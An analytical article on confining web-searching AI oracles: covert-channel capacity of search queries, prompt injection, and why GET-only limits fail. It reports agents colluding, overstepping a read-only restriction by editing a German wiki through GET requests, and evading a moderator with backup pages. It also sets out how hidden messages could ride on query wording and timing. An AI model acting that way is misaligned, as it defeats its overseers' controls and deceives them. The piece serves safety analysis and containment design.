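# Offline corpora, query proxies and audited retrieval for AI oracles that search the web

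## Oracles, limited answers and the addition of a search tool

An AI oracle is an AI system meant to affect the world only through its answers to questions. It has no body, no email account and no control over other machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum. He later analysed the idea at length with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in *Thinking inside the box* (2012).

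Systems that answer hard questions today usually search the web while they work. Every query or page request sends a message to someone else's computer, so an oracle with a search tool acts on the world before it answers. Engineers can limit this contact in several ways, from storing copies of the web to using cryptography that hides what a client is looking up, but most of these methods reduce what the system can find out. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what the oracle's restrictions were meant to achieve.

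### Why people proposed oracles

An AI that acts on its own needs goals that people find acceptable, and specifying such goals (the value alignment problem) has proved very difficult. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) describes the hope that researchers could build an oracle without first solving this problem, then use it to help design safer autonomous systems.

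*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter paper from the same team as *Thinking inside the box*, adds an argument from disagreement. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build their own values into an autonomous AI that they called safe, but they would all describe a safe oracle as a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. A safe oracle should therefore be much simpler to specify. The argument probably overstates the gain, because "stays in its box" is itself hard to define. The paper partly acknowledges this, noting that such a rule needs a rigorous definition of the system that covers its copies and modified copies.

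A box also doesn't restrict the AI's answers, which might persuade or trick people into letting it out. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in five games against people who stood to win $10 by keeping him in, and three of them let him out. Five games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they give reason to doubt that confinement is enough. The paper therefore suggests limiting the output as well, in the extreme case to "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

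### Two ways to make the answer safe

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out two designs for a deliberately pessimistic case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises reward, and has at least one possible output that leads to its release and to the highest reward available. In this case, an oracle free to output anything will choose such an output.

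Their low-bandwidth oracle may only choose its answer from a short list L that its designers have judged safe in advance. To build L for general questions, the designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and admit only messages shorter than that. The list also does part of the work of asking. If L holds the companies on a stock exchange, and the implicit question is which share will do best over the next week, the designers can pay a reward of

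R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where o is the company the oracle picks and r(o) is its rank at the end of the week. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. People always see the answer, so the design suits questions whose best answer stays the same once it is public.

Reward has to be episodic, meaning that the oracle gains only from its next answer. Otherwise it could deliver a dangerous message in harmless-looking instalments. Designers also cannot assume that running several oracles together is safe, because L × L, the set of all pairs of answers, may be unsafe even when L is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers under a safety limit of 5 bits, which allows 32 messages. Two oracles giving 5 bits each would cover it, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. This is safe if people can check and reward the first half before they start the second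 oracle. If they cannot judge the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain from the escape.

The counterfactual oracle has no limit on length, but it earns reward only in episodes whose answer nobody reads. With some small probability an erasure event E occurs. The answer o then goes to an automatic scorer and no person ever sees it. The scorer waits for the true value F (a share price in three months, say) and pays S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule: a formula whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. In every other episode the system shuts down with zero reward, and people read the answer afterwards. Nobody reads o when E happens, so o cannot move F. In symbols, with 𝔼 for expected value,

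𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E).

The oracle gets no reward for manipulating its readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result by diagramming causes and effects. The actual state of the world does not influence the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that state. A later variant, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), confines the erasures to the world model the system uses to plan.

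The drawback is that the oracle's answer describes a world in which nobody heard it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, whose profits changed when a prediction was made public. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network announced 6. As the design implies, the network's error went to zero in episodes where its prediction was erased and stayed above zero in episodes where it was public.

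In both designs, the system answers once. Armstrong's 2019 post *Contest*, which offered prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, specifies that the system runs for a single episode and that nobody asks it anything further until the episode ends.

### The loop of searching and reading

A system that researches a question on the web sends out many messages before it answers. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that research agents increasingly converge on one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this cycle. At each turn, the model produces reasoning and an action based on the history so far. A search adds its results to that history, and a final answer ends the loop.

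So later queries depend on earlier results. In one of their examples, an agent looking for a musician searches at turn 8 for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", which makes little sense without the first seven turns. Across the pairings of agent and search engine that Chen and colleagues tested, the average number of searches per question ranged from about 24 to about 42. The questions were hard and the searches went to a fixed collection of documents, so a casual question on the live web may need far fewer. Newer tools could raise the number. *OpenSaC* (2026), a programming library, groups requests whose inputs are already known into small programs, so one decision by the model can send a whole batch.

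The model also has a lot of freedom in what it searches for. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model in the comparison, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. An innocent explanation is that the models guess an answer and then look for confirmation. Still, someone who had only the question and all the retrieved pages could not account for most of the queries.

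### Why the loop defeats both designs

Call the outgoing messages that a system produces when it uses a tool its tool channel. Let Q be the set of queries it may send, and suppose it sends n of them before answering. Its output is then no longer a member of L. It is a member of

L × Qⁿ,

one vetted answer together with n messages that nobody has vetted. Nobody could vet them by hand, either: with just two permitted queries and thirty searches, Qⁿ already has more than a billion members.

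This is a worse form of the L × L problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution was to check and reward each piece before asking for the next, but a query is neither true nor false, and its usefulness can be judged only from the final answer. The n queries and the answer are therefore judged together, which is when Armstrong and O'Rourke expect collusion. Episodic reward does not help, because it removes only the motive to plan across questions, and all of these messages belong to one question. The audience also changes, since the queries go to a search company, website owners and anyone who can read their records, while the answer goes to the person who asked.

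The counterfactual oracle fails for a different reason. Erasure hides its answer but not the queries it has already sent, which outsiders see whether or not the episode is erased. If q is the whole sequence of queries, 𝔼(F | E, q) therefore need not equal 𝔼(F | E). For example, if the question concerns a share price and a trader with access to search data notices a burst of queries about the company's debts, the price can move even though no one will read the prediction.

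How the oracle gains from influencing the price depends on the scoring rule. Under the rule −(F − o)², the expected reward for the oracle's best answer is minus the variance of F. Queries that make the price more predictable therefore increase the expected reward, and a price that has collapsed to zero is very predictable. Armstrong and O'Rourke's general formula also yields the rule 2oF − o², which differs only by the term F². They could ignore that term because their oracle could not influence it, but an oracle with a search tool may be able to. Under the second rule, the expected reward for the best answer is the square of the expected price, so the oracle gains by pushing the price up. It cannot tell in advance which episodes will end in erasure, so it would send the same queries in all of them. The scorer is also vulnerable if it reads F from a web page, even one fixed beforehand, because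 the oracle's own requests may reach that page.

None of this is evidence that present search agents do such things. Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted designs that would hold against an arbitrarily capable system with bad aims, and against that opponent the guarantee is gone. (Whether a system with a restricted search tool still deserves the name of oracle is a separate dispute.)

Two kinds of harm can come through the tool channel. Leakage is information that reaches an outside observer. World influence is any change the system's queries or page requests cause outside the system, even if no one reads them. For example, a request might edit a page.

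### Where the trouble starts

The trouble can start with the system itself, with a page it reads, or with nobody in particular.

A system may deliberately send messages, either openly or hidden in a text's wording, order or timing rather than its plain meaning. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that in 2026, agents on web-retrieval tasks used an old German-language wiki to swap answers and tips, though they were apparently allowed to read the internet but not write to it. OpenAI called the episode misalignment, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

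A search tool also exposes a system to prompt injection, which is text on a page or in a file that an AI system reads as an instruction and obeys. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that it works because developers put their own instructions and the untrusted text into a single prompt, and current language models enforce no boundary between the two. CyberScoop quotes the same author's view that such attacks quite possibly "may never be totally mitigated" as attacks on databases can be. With a search tool, the main danger is an instruction to fetch an address with private data pasted into it, because the server receives the data along with the request. OpenAI notes in its guidance on links that agents open that loading an address can leak data even if the model mentions nothing sensitive to the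 user.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, roughly one in 120,000. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,300 instances. Around 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. The search was for known phrases, so it will have missed subtler wording, and many of the injections had benign purposes, such as protecting a site's content or exposing bots. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance with the injected instructions was highest, at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the model could see the structure of the page. A search agent will therefore seldom meet an effective injection by chance, but an attacker who can guess what the agent will look up has a better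 chance of reaching it with one.

The remaining source is carelessness. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, built 1,001 research tasks, most of which mix a company's private documents with public web pages. They showed a second model, the observer, only the agent's web queries, in order. In their example, the agent searches twice for the 2020 online traffic growth of a company called Lee's Market, finds the figure of 15% in a private file, and then includes that number in its next web query, which is about something else. Each query looks harmless alone, but together they let the observer conclude that Lee's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020. This is called the mosaic effect. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, revealed at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs before it was trained to avoid leaks. Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke leaks and let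 the observer see every query, so the rate in ordinary use could well be lower. A person reading the queries might notice a leak like this one, whereas a well-hidden message looks like an ordinary search.

### Six measures

Designers can intervene at several points between the system and the live web.

- A frozen snapshot is a stored copy of web pages, with its own search index, that no longer contacts the live web.
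- A cache is a store of pages fetched earlier, which may or may not contact the live web when a page is missing.
- A query proxy is a separate program between the system and the search engine that rewrites, delays, merges or refuses queries.
- Private information retrieval (PIR) is cryptography that lets a client fetch a record without the server learning which one.
- A rate limit caps the number of queries or page requests that the system may send in a given time.
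- A query log keeps a record of the outgoing messages for people or programs to audit.

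## How many bits a search query can carry

To compare these measures, designers need a number for how much gets out. They can count leakage in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes N that an observer can tell apart:

leakage = log₂ N.

An observer who can tell only whether a query arrived learns at most 1 bit, because there are two possible outcomes. An observer who sees which of 1,024 possible answers an oracle chose learns at most 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Outcomes that look the same to the observer count as one, so the same query can leak a lot to a search company and almost nothing to an internet provider. Bits from independent choices add, because the numbers of outcomes multiply.

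If noise blurs the observer's view, the amount is smaller. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the standard formula,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where X is what the system sent and Y is what the observer saw. H(X) is the observer's uncertainty about X beforehand, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With no noise and N equally likely outcomes, the formula gives log₂ N. Older models of information flow showed only whether information could pass at all, and Millen (1987) connected them to Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures how much. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same logarithm to the outputs of AI agents.

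### Lampson's confinement problem

The underlying problem is much older than AI search tools. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's service program. The program needs the data to do its work but must not pass it to its owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough. For example, the owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson thought a strict format for bills would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take far more drastic steps.

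Some routes were never meant to carry messages. For example, the program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can read the message from the changes in speed. Lampson called these routes covert channels. Moskowitz and Kang use the term more broadly, for any communication channel that exists in a computer system contrary to its design. A search query resembles the bill, because it has to be sent and its exact form can carry extra information. Its timing resembles the load on the machine.

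Lampson's remedies fit a search tool badly. One rule is that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, that one must be confined too, but an oracle's operator can't confine a commercial search engine. Another remedy is masking, in which the customer determines everything that enters the channel. With a bill, for example, the customer can calculate the amount and let the seller accept or refuse it. With a search tool, someone other than the oracle would have to choose every query and its timing, which defeats much of the purpose of letting it do research. The remaining option is to accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity, which Lampson described as cheaper.

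### What carries the message, and who sees it

*AgenticOS* (2026) describes an operating system for AI agents that forbids raw data streams, but notes that some covert channels will remain. An agent can still send information by varying the timing of its calls, the length of its outputs, whether it makes a call at all, and its choice among legitimate phrasings or orderings. In a search tool, it can use the wording, order, timing and number of its queries, and its choice of which result to open.

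The search provider sees the full text of every query, with its time and place in the sequence. It doesn't necessarily see which result the system opens, because the system can request the page directly from the website. The website's owner sees that request but not requests to other sites, and usually not the query that led to it. The owner may also be able to recognise the visitor. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the traces that six AI web agents left in request timing, network signals and browser behaviour. Claude, for instance, sent requests quickly and Gemini slowly, both at a consistent pace. An owner waiting for a hidden message could use such traces to pick out the sender.

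An internet provider or office firewall sees less. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studies a network observer who can see which sites an agent contacts, the order and timing of the contacts, and packet sizes. Encryption hides the queries, full page addresses and page contents. Site names and timing were still enough to recover over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, by the researchers' own measure. They assumed that the user had no VPN and that site names were unencrypted, so an operator who uses these protections would reveal less.

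The operator, meaning whoever runs the oracle, can see everything if the system keeps a log. The public sees only what someone publishes, such as search statistics, page-view counters or the edit history of a wiki.

### An example with twenty queries

Take an oracle that may give one of 1,024 answers, or 10 bits. Before answering, it sends 20 queries of 8 words each, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 words. Since 8,192 = 2¹³, each word can carry 13 bits and each query 104. After each query the system opens one of 10 results, which adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. It can also send each query in any one of 60 seconds, which adds log₂ 60 ≈ 5.91 bits. The ceiling is therefore

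20 × (104 + 3.32 + 5.91) ≈ 2,265 bits.

That is more than 220 times the size of the answer and enough for about 283 characters of plain text at 8 bits each. Even one word of a query can carry more bits than the answer.

| Carrier | Choices in the example | Ceiling | Outsiders who see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 8 words from 8,192, 20 times | 2,080 bits | Search provider |
| Result opened | 1 of 10, 20 times | 66 bits | Website owners (own pages only), network (site names only) |
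| Timing | 1 of 60 seconds, 20 times | 118 bits | Search provider, network |
| Order | Already counted in the wording | 0 extra bits | Search provider |
| Number of queries | 0 to 20 | 4.4 bits alone | Search provider, network (roughly) |

The order of the queries adds nothing to the 2,080 bits, which already treat the queries as a sequence. If someone else fixed the wording of 20 different queries, the system could still convey about 61 bits by choosing among their 20! possible orders. Letting the system choose how many queries to send, from 0 to 20, adds almost nothing to the total because nearly all the possible sequences have the full 20 queries. The number of queries alone can carry at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits.

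No single outsider necessarily receives all 2,265 bits. The search provider can receive about 2,198 from wording and timing. The network can receive about 185 from timing and the choice of result, if the ten results are always on different sites. A website owner with one page among the ten learns from each choice only whether the system opened that page, at most 1 bit per query.

The example also assumes that the system can open only pages from the list of results. If it could write its own web addresses, it could put far more text into each request.

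### How many searches agents make

Twenty queries is typical for a hard research question and high for everyday use. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, gave six agents 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The agents' median number of searches per question ranged from 14 to 33, and the most accurate agent searched least. On the open web, four of the agents made about 65 to 81 tool calls per question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, tested a small model with two search engines on a sample from the same benchmark and recorded about 18 to 19 tool calls per question.

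For everyday use, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 people. When a prompt led to a web search, the average number of queries ranged from 1.8 for Claude to 4.55 for Grok. Almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15 terms, and the search engines returned between about 5 and 14 results per query on average, so 8 words and 10 results are reasonable values. The 60 seconds are also plausible. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied 14.44 million requests that agents sent to an open search service, and found that 89% of the gaps between steps were under a minute. More than 90% of the sessions with several turns had at most ten steps.

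Each query adds about 113 bits, so the ceiling would be about 566 bits for 5 queries and about 3,740 for 33.

The least realistic assumption is that the system opens a page after every query. The agents that Liu and Zhu tested opened a median of one to three pages per question. If a system opens exactly three pages over 20 queries, and never more than one per query, it can choose from C(20,3) × 10³ = 1,140,000 patterns, or about 20 bits instead of 66. But agents that write long reports can open far more pages than this assumes. Those that Jeong and colleagues studied visited 70 to 140 sites per prompt.

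An agent's usual number of searches isn't a safe limit either. *DeepStress* (2026) found that agents based on GPT models searched much more at high reasoning effort, and generally even more when they received worse documents. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) reports that people tend to give up on an unsatisfactory search after two or three reformulations, whereas agents can continue for a very long time. So the ceiling of 2,265 bits holds only if something outside the system stops it after 20 queries.

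### Why the real leak should be smaller

A system can use the full 104 bits of a query only if it sends arbitrary strings of 8 words. A query like "Walnut treaty seldom orbit clerk violet hinge Tuesday" would find nothing useful, and anyone who read it would wonder what it was for. If the system instead chooses each query from 1,000 that look sensible and find roughly the same pages, the wording carries about 10 bits per query, or 200 bits over 20 queries. The 1,000 is only an illustration, but even this smaller channel is 20 times as large as the answer.

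Evidence is mixed on how freely a system chooses what goes into its queries. Amani and colleagues traced most query terms to the conversation or to earlier search results, and only a small share to the model's own knowledge. An observer who knew the conversation could therefore guess many of the words. The *LiveBrowseComp* result suggests more freedom, but it concerns the key information in queries on a difficult benchmark, not individual terms in everyday chats. Hard questions probably leave more room for a hidden message.

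In Liu and Zhu's tests, between 77.5% and 93.6% of search steps produced no new evidence, so a query that a system sent purely as a signal wouldn't stand out for being useless.

Noise lowers the maximum further, especially for timing. If network delays mean an observer can place each query only within a 10-second window, the 60 possible send times become 6 distinguishable ones, and timing carries about 52 bits instead of 118. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get a message through any noise short of total, but the message then travels more slowly, and 20 queries leave little room for repetition.

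A hidden message also needs a receiver who can see the queries and knows the code. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into its measure of hidden content, which is the benefit a message gives to a reader who knows the code minus the benefit it gives to an equally capable reader who doesn't. On this measure, a message in a code that only the sender knows leaks nothing, however many bits it could carry.

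Relying on the absence of a receiver would be unwise. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, cites cryptographic work in which two agents agree on a secret key during an innocent-looking exchange, without having shared one beforehand. This would be harder for a search agent than for two agents in conversation, because the search agent could receive replies only through pages or search results that the other party influences. But Schroeder de Witt also cites experiments in which language models settled on the same conventions without discussing them, and two copies of one model might need very little preparation.

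### When a few bits are enough

The ceiling can also give false comfort, because capacity measures the room for a message and not its importance. Suppose observers know that a company plans to buy one of four rivals, and the company's oracle searches for the pension debts of one of them. The query reveals the likely target. That is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and it is the whole secret. The query looks entirely natural and the observer needs no code, so neither of the conditions that shrink a hidden message offers any protection here. (World influence is further still from anything that bits measure. A request that deletes a record may carry almost no information.)

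Schroeder de Witt argues that a strategic agent can choose to leak the most damaging bits, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis, while an ordinary leaky program has no reason to. If the sender and receiver both recognise which fact matters most, a single bit is enough to send "yes" or "no". A limit on capacity therefore limits harm only if the sender isn't strategic, the two parties have too little in common to settle on a harmful fact, or the capacity is smaller than the uncertainty about that fact. Designers can count only on the last of these conditions against the arbitrarily intelligent oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed, so the capacity must be less than 1 bit for a yes-or-no fact whose answers are equally likely. This is a worst case, and the evidence that present models can coordinate so well is preliminary.

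There is no single number of bits at which messages become dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke's 5 bits was an illustration, and their limit concerned messages that people would read as answers. An oracle would probably need at least several sentences to persuade a stranger or explain a plan to them, but it needs only 5 bits to pick one of 32 plans that a receiver already has.

Security engineers have also set limits by speed. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, treats rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that rate. It accepts rates below 1 bit per second in most settings, and recommends that systems be able to audit any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. If the 20 queries go out over 20 minutes, the example carries about 1.9 bits per second, and the timing alone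 carries just under the audit threshold. These standards fit an oracle poorly, because a channel at 1 bit per second passes 3,600 bits in an hour, more than the whole example.

Moskowitz and Kang show that a channel can leak a short message even if its long-run rate is zero. In their example, the first bit takes 1 unit of time to send, the second takes 2, the third 4, and so on. The average rate falls towards zero as the message grows, yet the first 4 bits get through without error in 15 units. They propose that a security standard should also state how many bits may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. An oracle's designers could set such a limit for each question.

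The right limit depends on what the system knows. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* separates systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a fast, continuous leak would. An oracle may hold secrets that fall into either category. At 2,265 bits per question, it would need about 3.5 million questions to send out a 1-gigabyte file, so even a loose limit on bits protects the file well. But the name of a takeover target fits into one query, so to protect it, designers have to control what the queries are about or who can read them.

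## How reading the live web changes it

The number of bits leaked measures how much an observer could learn from a query, but not world influence, which is the change that queries and page requests cause outside the system. World influence can be large even when leakage is close to zero.

Leakage and influence often occur together, but either can occur alone. A message posted on a public page involves both, because it changes the page and strangers can read it. If an employee of a search company reads a query about a firm's debts and does nothing with it, the query has leaked information, but its only influence is an entry in a log. That leak can still lead to influence later, for instance if the employee sells the firm's shares. A request that makes a badly built website delete a record has influence, but it leaks nothing if nobody ever looks at it.

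Designers need to distinguish the two because fixing one may not fix the other. For example, encryption can stop a server from reading a query, but the server still has to do the work of answering it.

### GET requests and the meaning of "safe"

Programs fetch web pages over HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol. Every request includes a method, which specifies the kind of action the client wants. GET asks for a copy of whatever is at an address, and POST sends the server data to process. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard, also known as RFC 9110, lists form submissions and bulletin-board messages among the uses of POST. An obvious way to let an AI system read the web but not write to it is therefore to allow GET requests and refuse all others.

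The rule relies on the standard's idea of a "safe" method, which Infusionsoft's programming guide *HTTP Methods* summarises. A method is safe if its meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET is safe in this sense and POST isn't.

The definition concerns what the client asks for, and the server may do something else. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, part of Mozilla's developer documentation, notes that a server can still write to a log or update its statistics when it answers a GET. *#19.1 HTTP method 共同研究會* (2022), notes from a programmers' meetup, quotes the specification's broader caveat that nothing in the definition prevents someone from building a site where a safe method has side effects, including harmful ones. RFC 2068, an earlier version of the standard, called the arrangement a "convention" (reproduced in Connected: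 Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*).

This division of responsibility is sensible for ordinary browsing. If a browser fetches a page in advance to save time and the site deletes something as a result, the site is at fault. But an oracle's designers care mainly about whether the deletion happens, not whose fault it is.

A filter between the oracle and the web can't easily detect whether a GET request will change a site, because it sees the word GET and an address. Fielding explains that an address may stand for a stored file, a view of a database or a program that the server runs with the request as its input, and that only the server has to distinguish between them. The filter could refuse addresses that contain words like "edit" or "delete", but a site's programmers can name their commands anything.

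A GET-only rule can also make leakage worse. GET normally carries data in the address, which servers routinely log, whereas POST carries it in the body of the request. Fielding warns that forms using GET can put sensitive information in the address and suggests POST as one remedy, but a GET-only rule prevents operators from using it.

### A wiki that accepted edits by GET

DSEWiki, the German wiki where AI agents swapped answers in 2026, ran on software that breaks the convention, a version of UseModWiki, whose 1.0 release came out in 2003. The wiki is a site for programmers. It is about 25 years old, and people had edited it only about 20 times in the previous decade.

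Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, traced the fault to the component that reads incoming requests, which looks up a value the same way whether it came in the address of a GET or in a form sent by POST. TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* reports that a check of the source code found that the wiki software does not check how a request arrived. A suitable address is therefore enough to edit a page. Willison adds that the programming language PHP has the same kind of mixed lookup, as did Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, until 2015. Other old sites may well have the same fault.

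Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, reconstructed what happened from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI had given the agents a timed task that involved looking things up online, and tried to prevent them from writing by limiting them to GET requests on almost all sites.

Each agent received a series of questions, usually five. In one example, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a 43-minute break to prepare, and then about a minute for each later question. According to TNW, each question asked for a statistic about the next state or country on a shuffled list. Many agents worked through the same list in the same order but at different speeds, so one that was ahead could post answers for those behind. One agent posted the figure for Nevada, 20,369, and another agent that reached the Nevada question twenty minutes later answered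 at once.

Agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May. For about two weeks they left test edits on practice pages, mostly just the word "test". On 24 May they first managed to edit DSEWiki, where they began by posting lists of links useful for their tasks. A human moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and cleaned it up.

On 16 June the activity grew sharply. The agents started addressing messages to each other and made about 13,000 edits over the next week. The moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. On 19 June an agent noticed that he was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Others copied the idea. The agents also looked for other ways around their restrictions, and at least one worked.

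Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The edits stopped the next day, apart from a short return on 1 and 2 July. The moderator, who had restored the front page nine times, spent another five weeks cleaning up.

Von Arx and colleagues found the wiki in late August and published their report on 4 September. They counted about 18,000 posts, roughly 17,000 of them on DSEWiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Their search method suggests that such sites are easy to find. They reasoned that an agent in this position would want a site that needed no sign-up, had no filter against bots and accepted writing by GET. They then asked a publicly available language model, Kimi K3, what software would fit. When they asked specifically about forums and early wikis, UseModWiki came second on its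 list of wikis.

The researchers could see what the agents wrote but not their reasoning, and they don't know whether OpenAI was training the agents or testing them. The link to OpenAI is strong, however. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which summarises Reuters reporting, notes that about half the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI. Much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

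OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). NDTV reported in *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* that OpenAI later said it hadn't disclosed the activity because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Nolan found that the European Commission had also received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but the Commission wouldn't say when. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected behaviour, including cases of models using websites or software repositories to communicate.

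Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, concludes that limiting an AI to GET requests can't make it safe, a question debated since WebGPT, an early web-searching model from OpenAI. The limit clearly can't guarantee safety, but that doesn't make it useless. TNW notes that it works on almost every website, and the agents spent about two weeks finding one where it didn't. But they needed only one such site, and a limit that fails on a handful of obscure websites gives little protection against a system that searches for them.

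### Further sites, and queries on public display

After the report came out, volunteers began looking for more traces. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents had used. His group of volunteers says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds are a few posts, and many lack independent confirmation. For most of the sites, nobody has yet identified the company behind the agents.

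Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another. On some simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

A different case, at Vanderbilt University, apparently involved no editing. Agents requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The university publishes a page of visitor statistics, and the requests wrote the agents' queries for US crime data into a public log. Presumably the statistics page listed the addresses visitors requested, including any text an agent had added to them. If so, the server only kept statistics, which MDN says a server may do when answering a safe request. The agents' text became public because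 the university also publishes those statistics.

OpenAI's own staff seem to have left a similar trail when they visited the German wiki, presumably only to read. The wiki publishes its visitors' IP addresses, and Von Arx and colleagues used these records to infer that OpenAI had found the message board. On 26 June alone, the wiki recorded visits from 33 addresses linked to the company.

A designer can't prevent this by filtering out requests that look like edits, because the outcome depends on whether the receiving site publishes its logs. The site's owners can start doing so at any time.

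### Load, cost and people who react

Under the HTTP specification, reasonable use of a safe method isn't expected to place an unusual burden on a server. A single request rarely does, but agents can send many. Nolan doesn't report that the requests to Vanderbilt disrupted anything. In a separate incident, an OpenAI server that supplied software packages to agents failed under their load between 4 and 6 July, according to Von Arx and colleagues' timeline, which draws on OpenAI's account. OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the server. Agents had also been passing information to each other through the company's package system, so ordinary downloads may not explain all of the load.

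Agents can put a heavy load on a website without any bad intention. If a thousand copies of an agent each work on a question about the same small website, and each opens 20 of its pages, the site receives 20,000 requests. Each copy has behaved reasonably, but the owner may have to pay for the traffic, or the site may become too slow to use.

Requests can also have effects through the people and programs that monitor traffic. On 27 June, during that same incident, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to the company's own evaluations and decided that they didn't need to stop the run. The consequences were minor, but the traffic had triggered a program and given people work to do without anyone reading a message in it. Other programs could respond with larger effects. For example, a shop's software might raise a product's price after a burst of interest,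 or a website might block a whole group of visitors.

Reactions like these are hard to predict from the request. An oracle's designers can inspect a query for dangerous content, but they can't see the alarms, pricing rules and human habits on the receiving side.

### Traces that later agents read

A change to the web can also affect other AI systems. Anthropic saw this when testing its models on BrowseComp, a set of questions that are hard to answer by searching. Some commercial websites automatically create a lasting page for each search a visitor makes, which search engines can then find. The agents' queries had created such pages, and one agent that found them correctly concluded that several AI agents had already searched for the answer to the same puzzle.

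The addresses of those pages could preserve an earlier agent's guesses or its way of breaking up the question, even if the pages contained no answers. Later agents with the same question are quite likely to find them, because the question limits which searches make sense and the agents tend to run similar ones. Each new run can add more pages. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. Ants can coordinate this way without meeting, because each ant that follows a scent trail reinforces it for the next.

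It isn't clear how much such leftovers help. Knowing that someone has tried a search before is usually of little use, but a system may learn from the leftovers that it is being tested, and it might then behave differently.

Messages that agents leave deliberately are more useful. According to the law firm Steptoe, separate runs in security tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, mostly of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, stored instructions and files for later agents in a public software repository. In another case, which the nonprofit Redwood Research helped investigate, OpenAI agents used a shared message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

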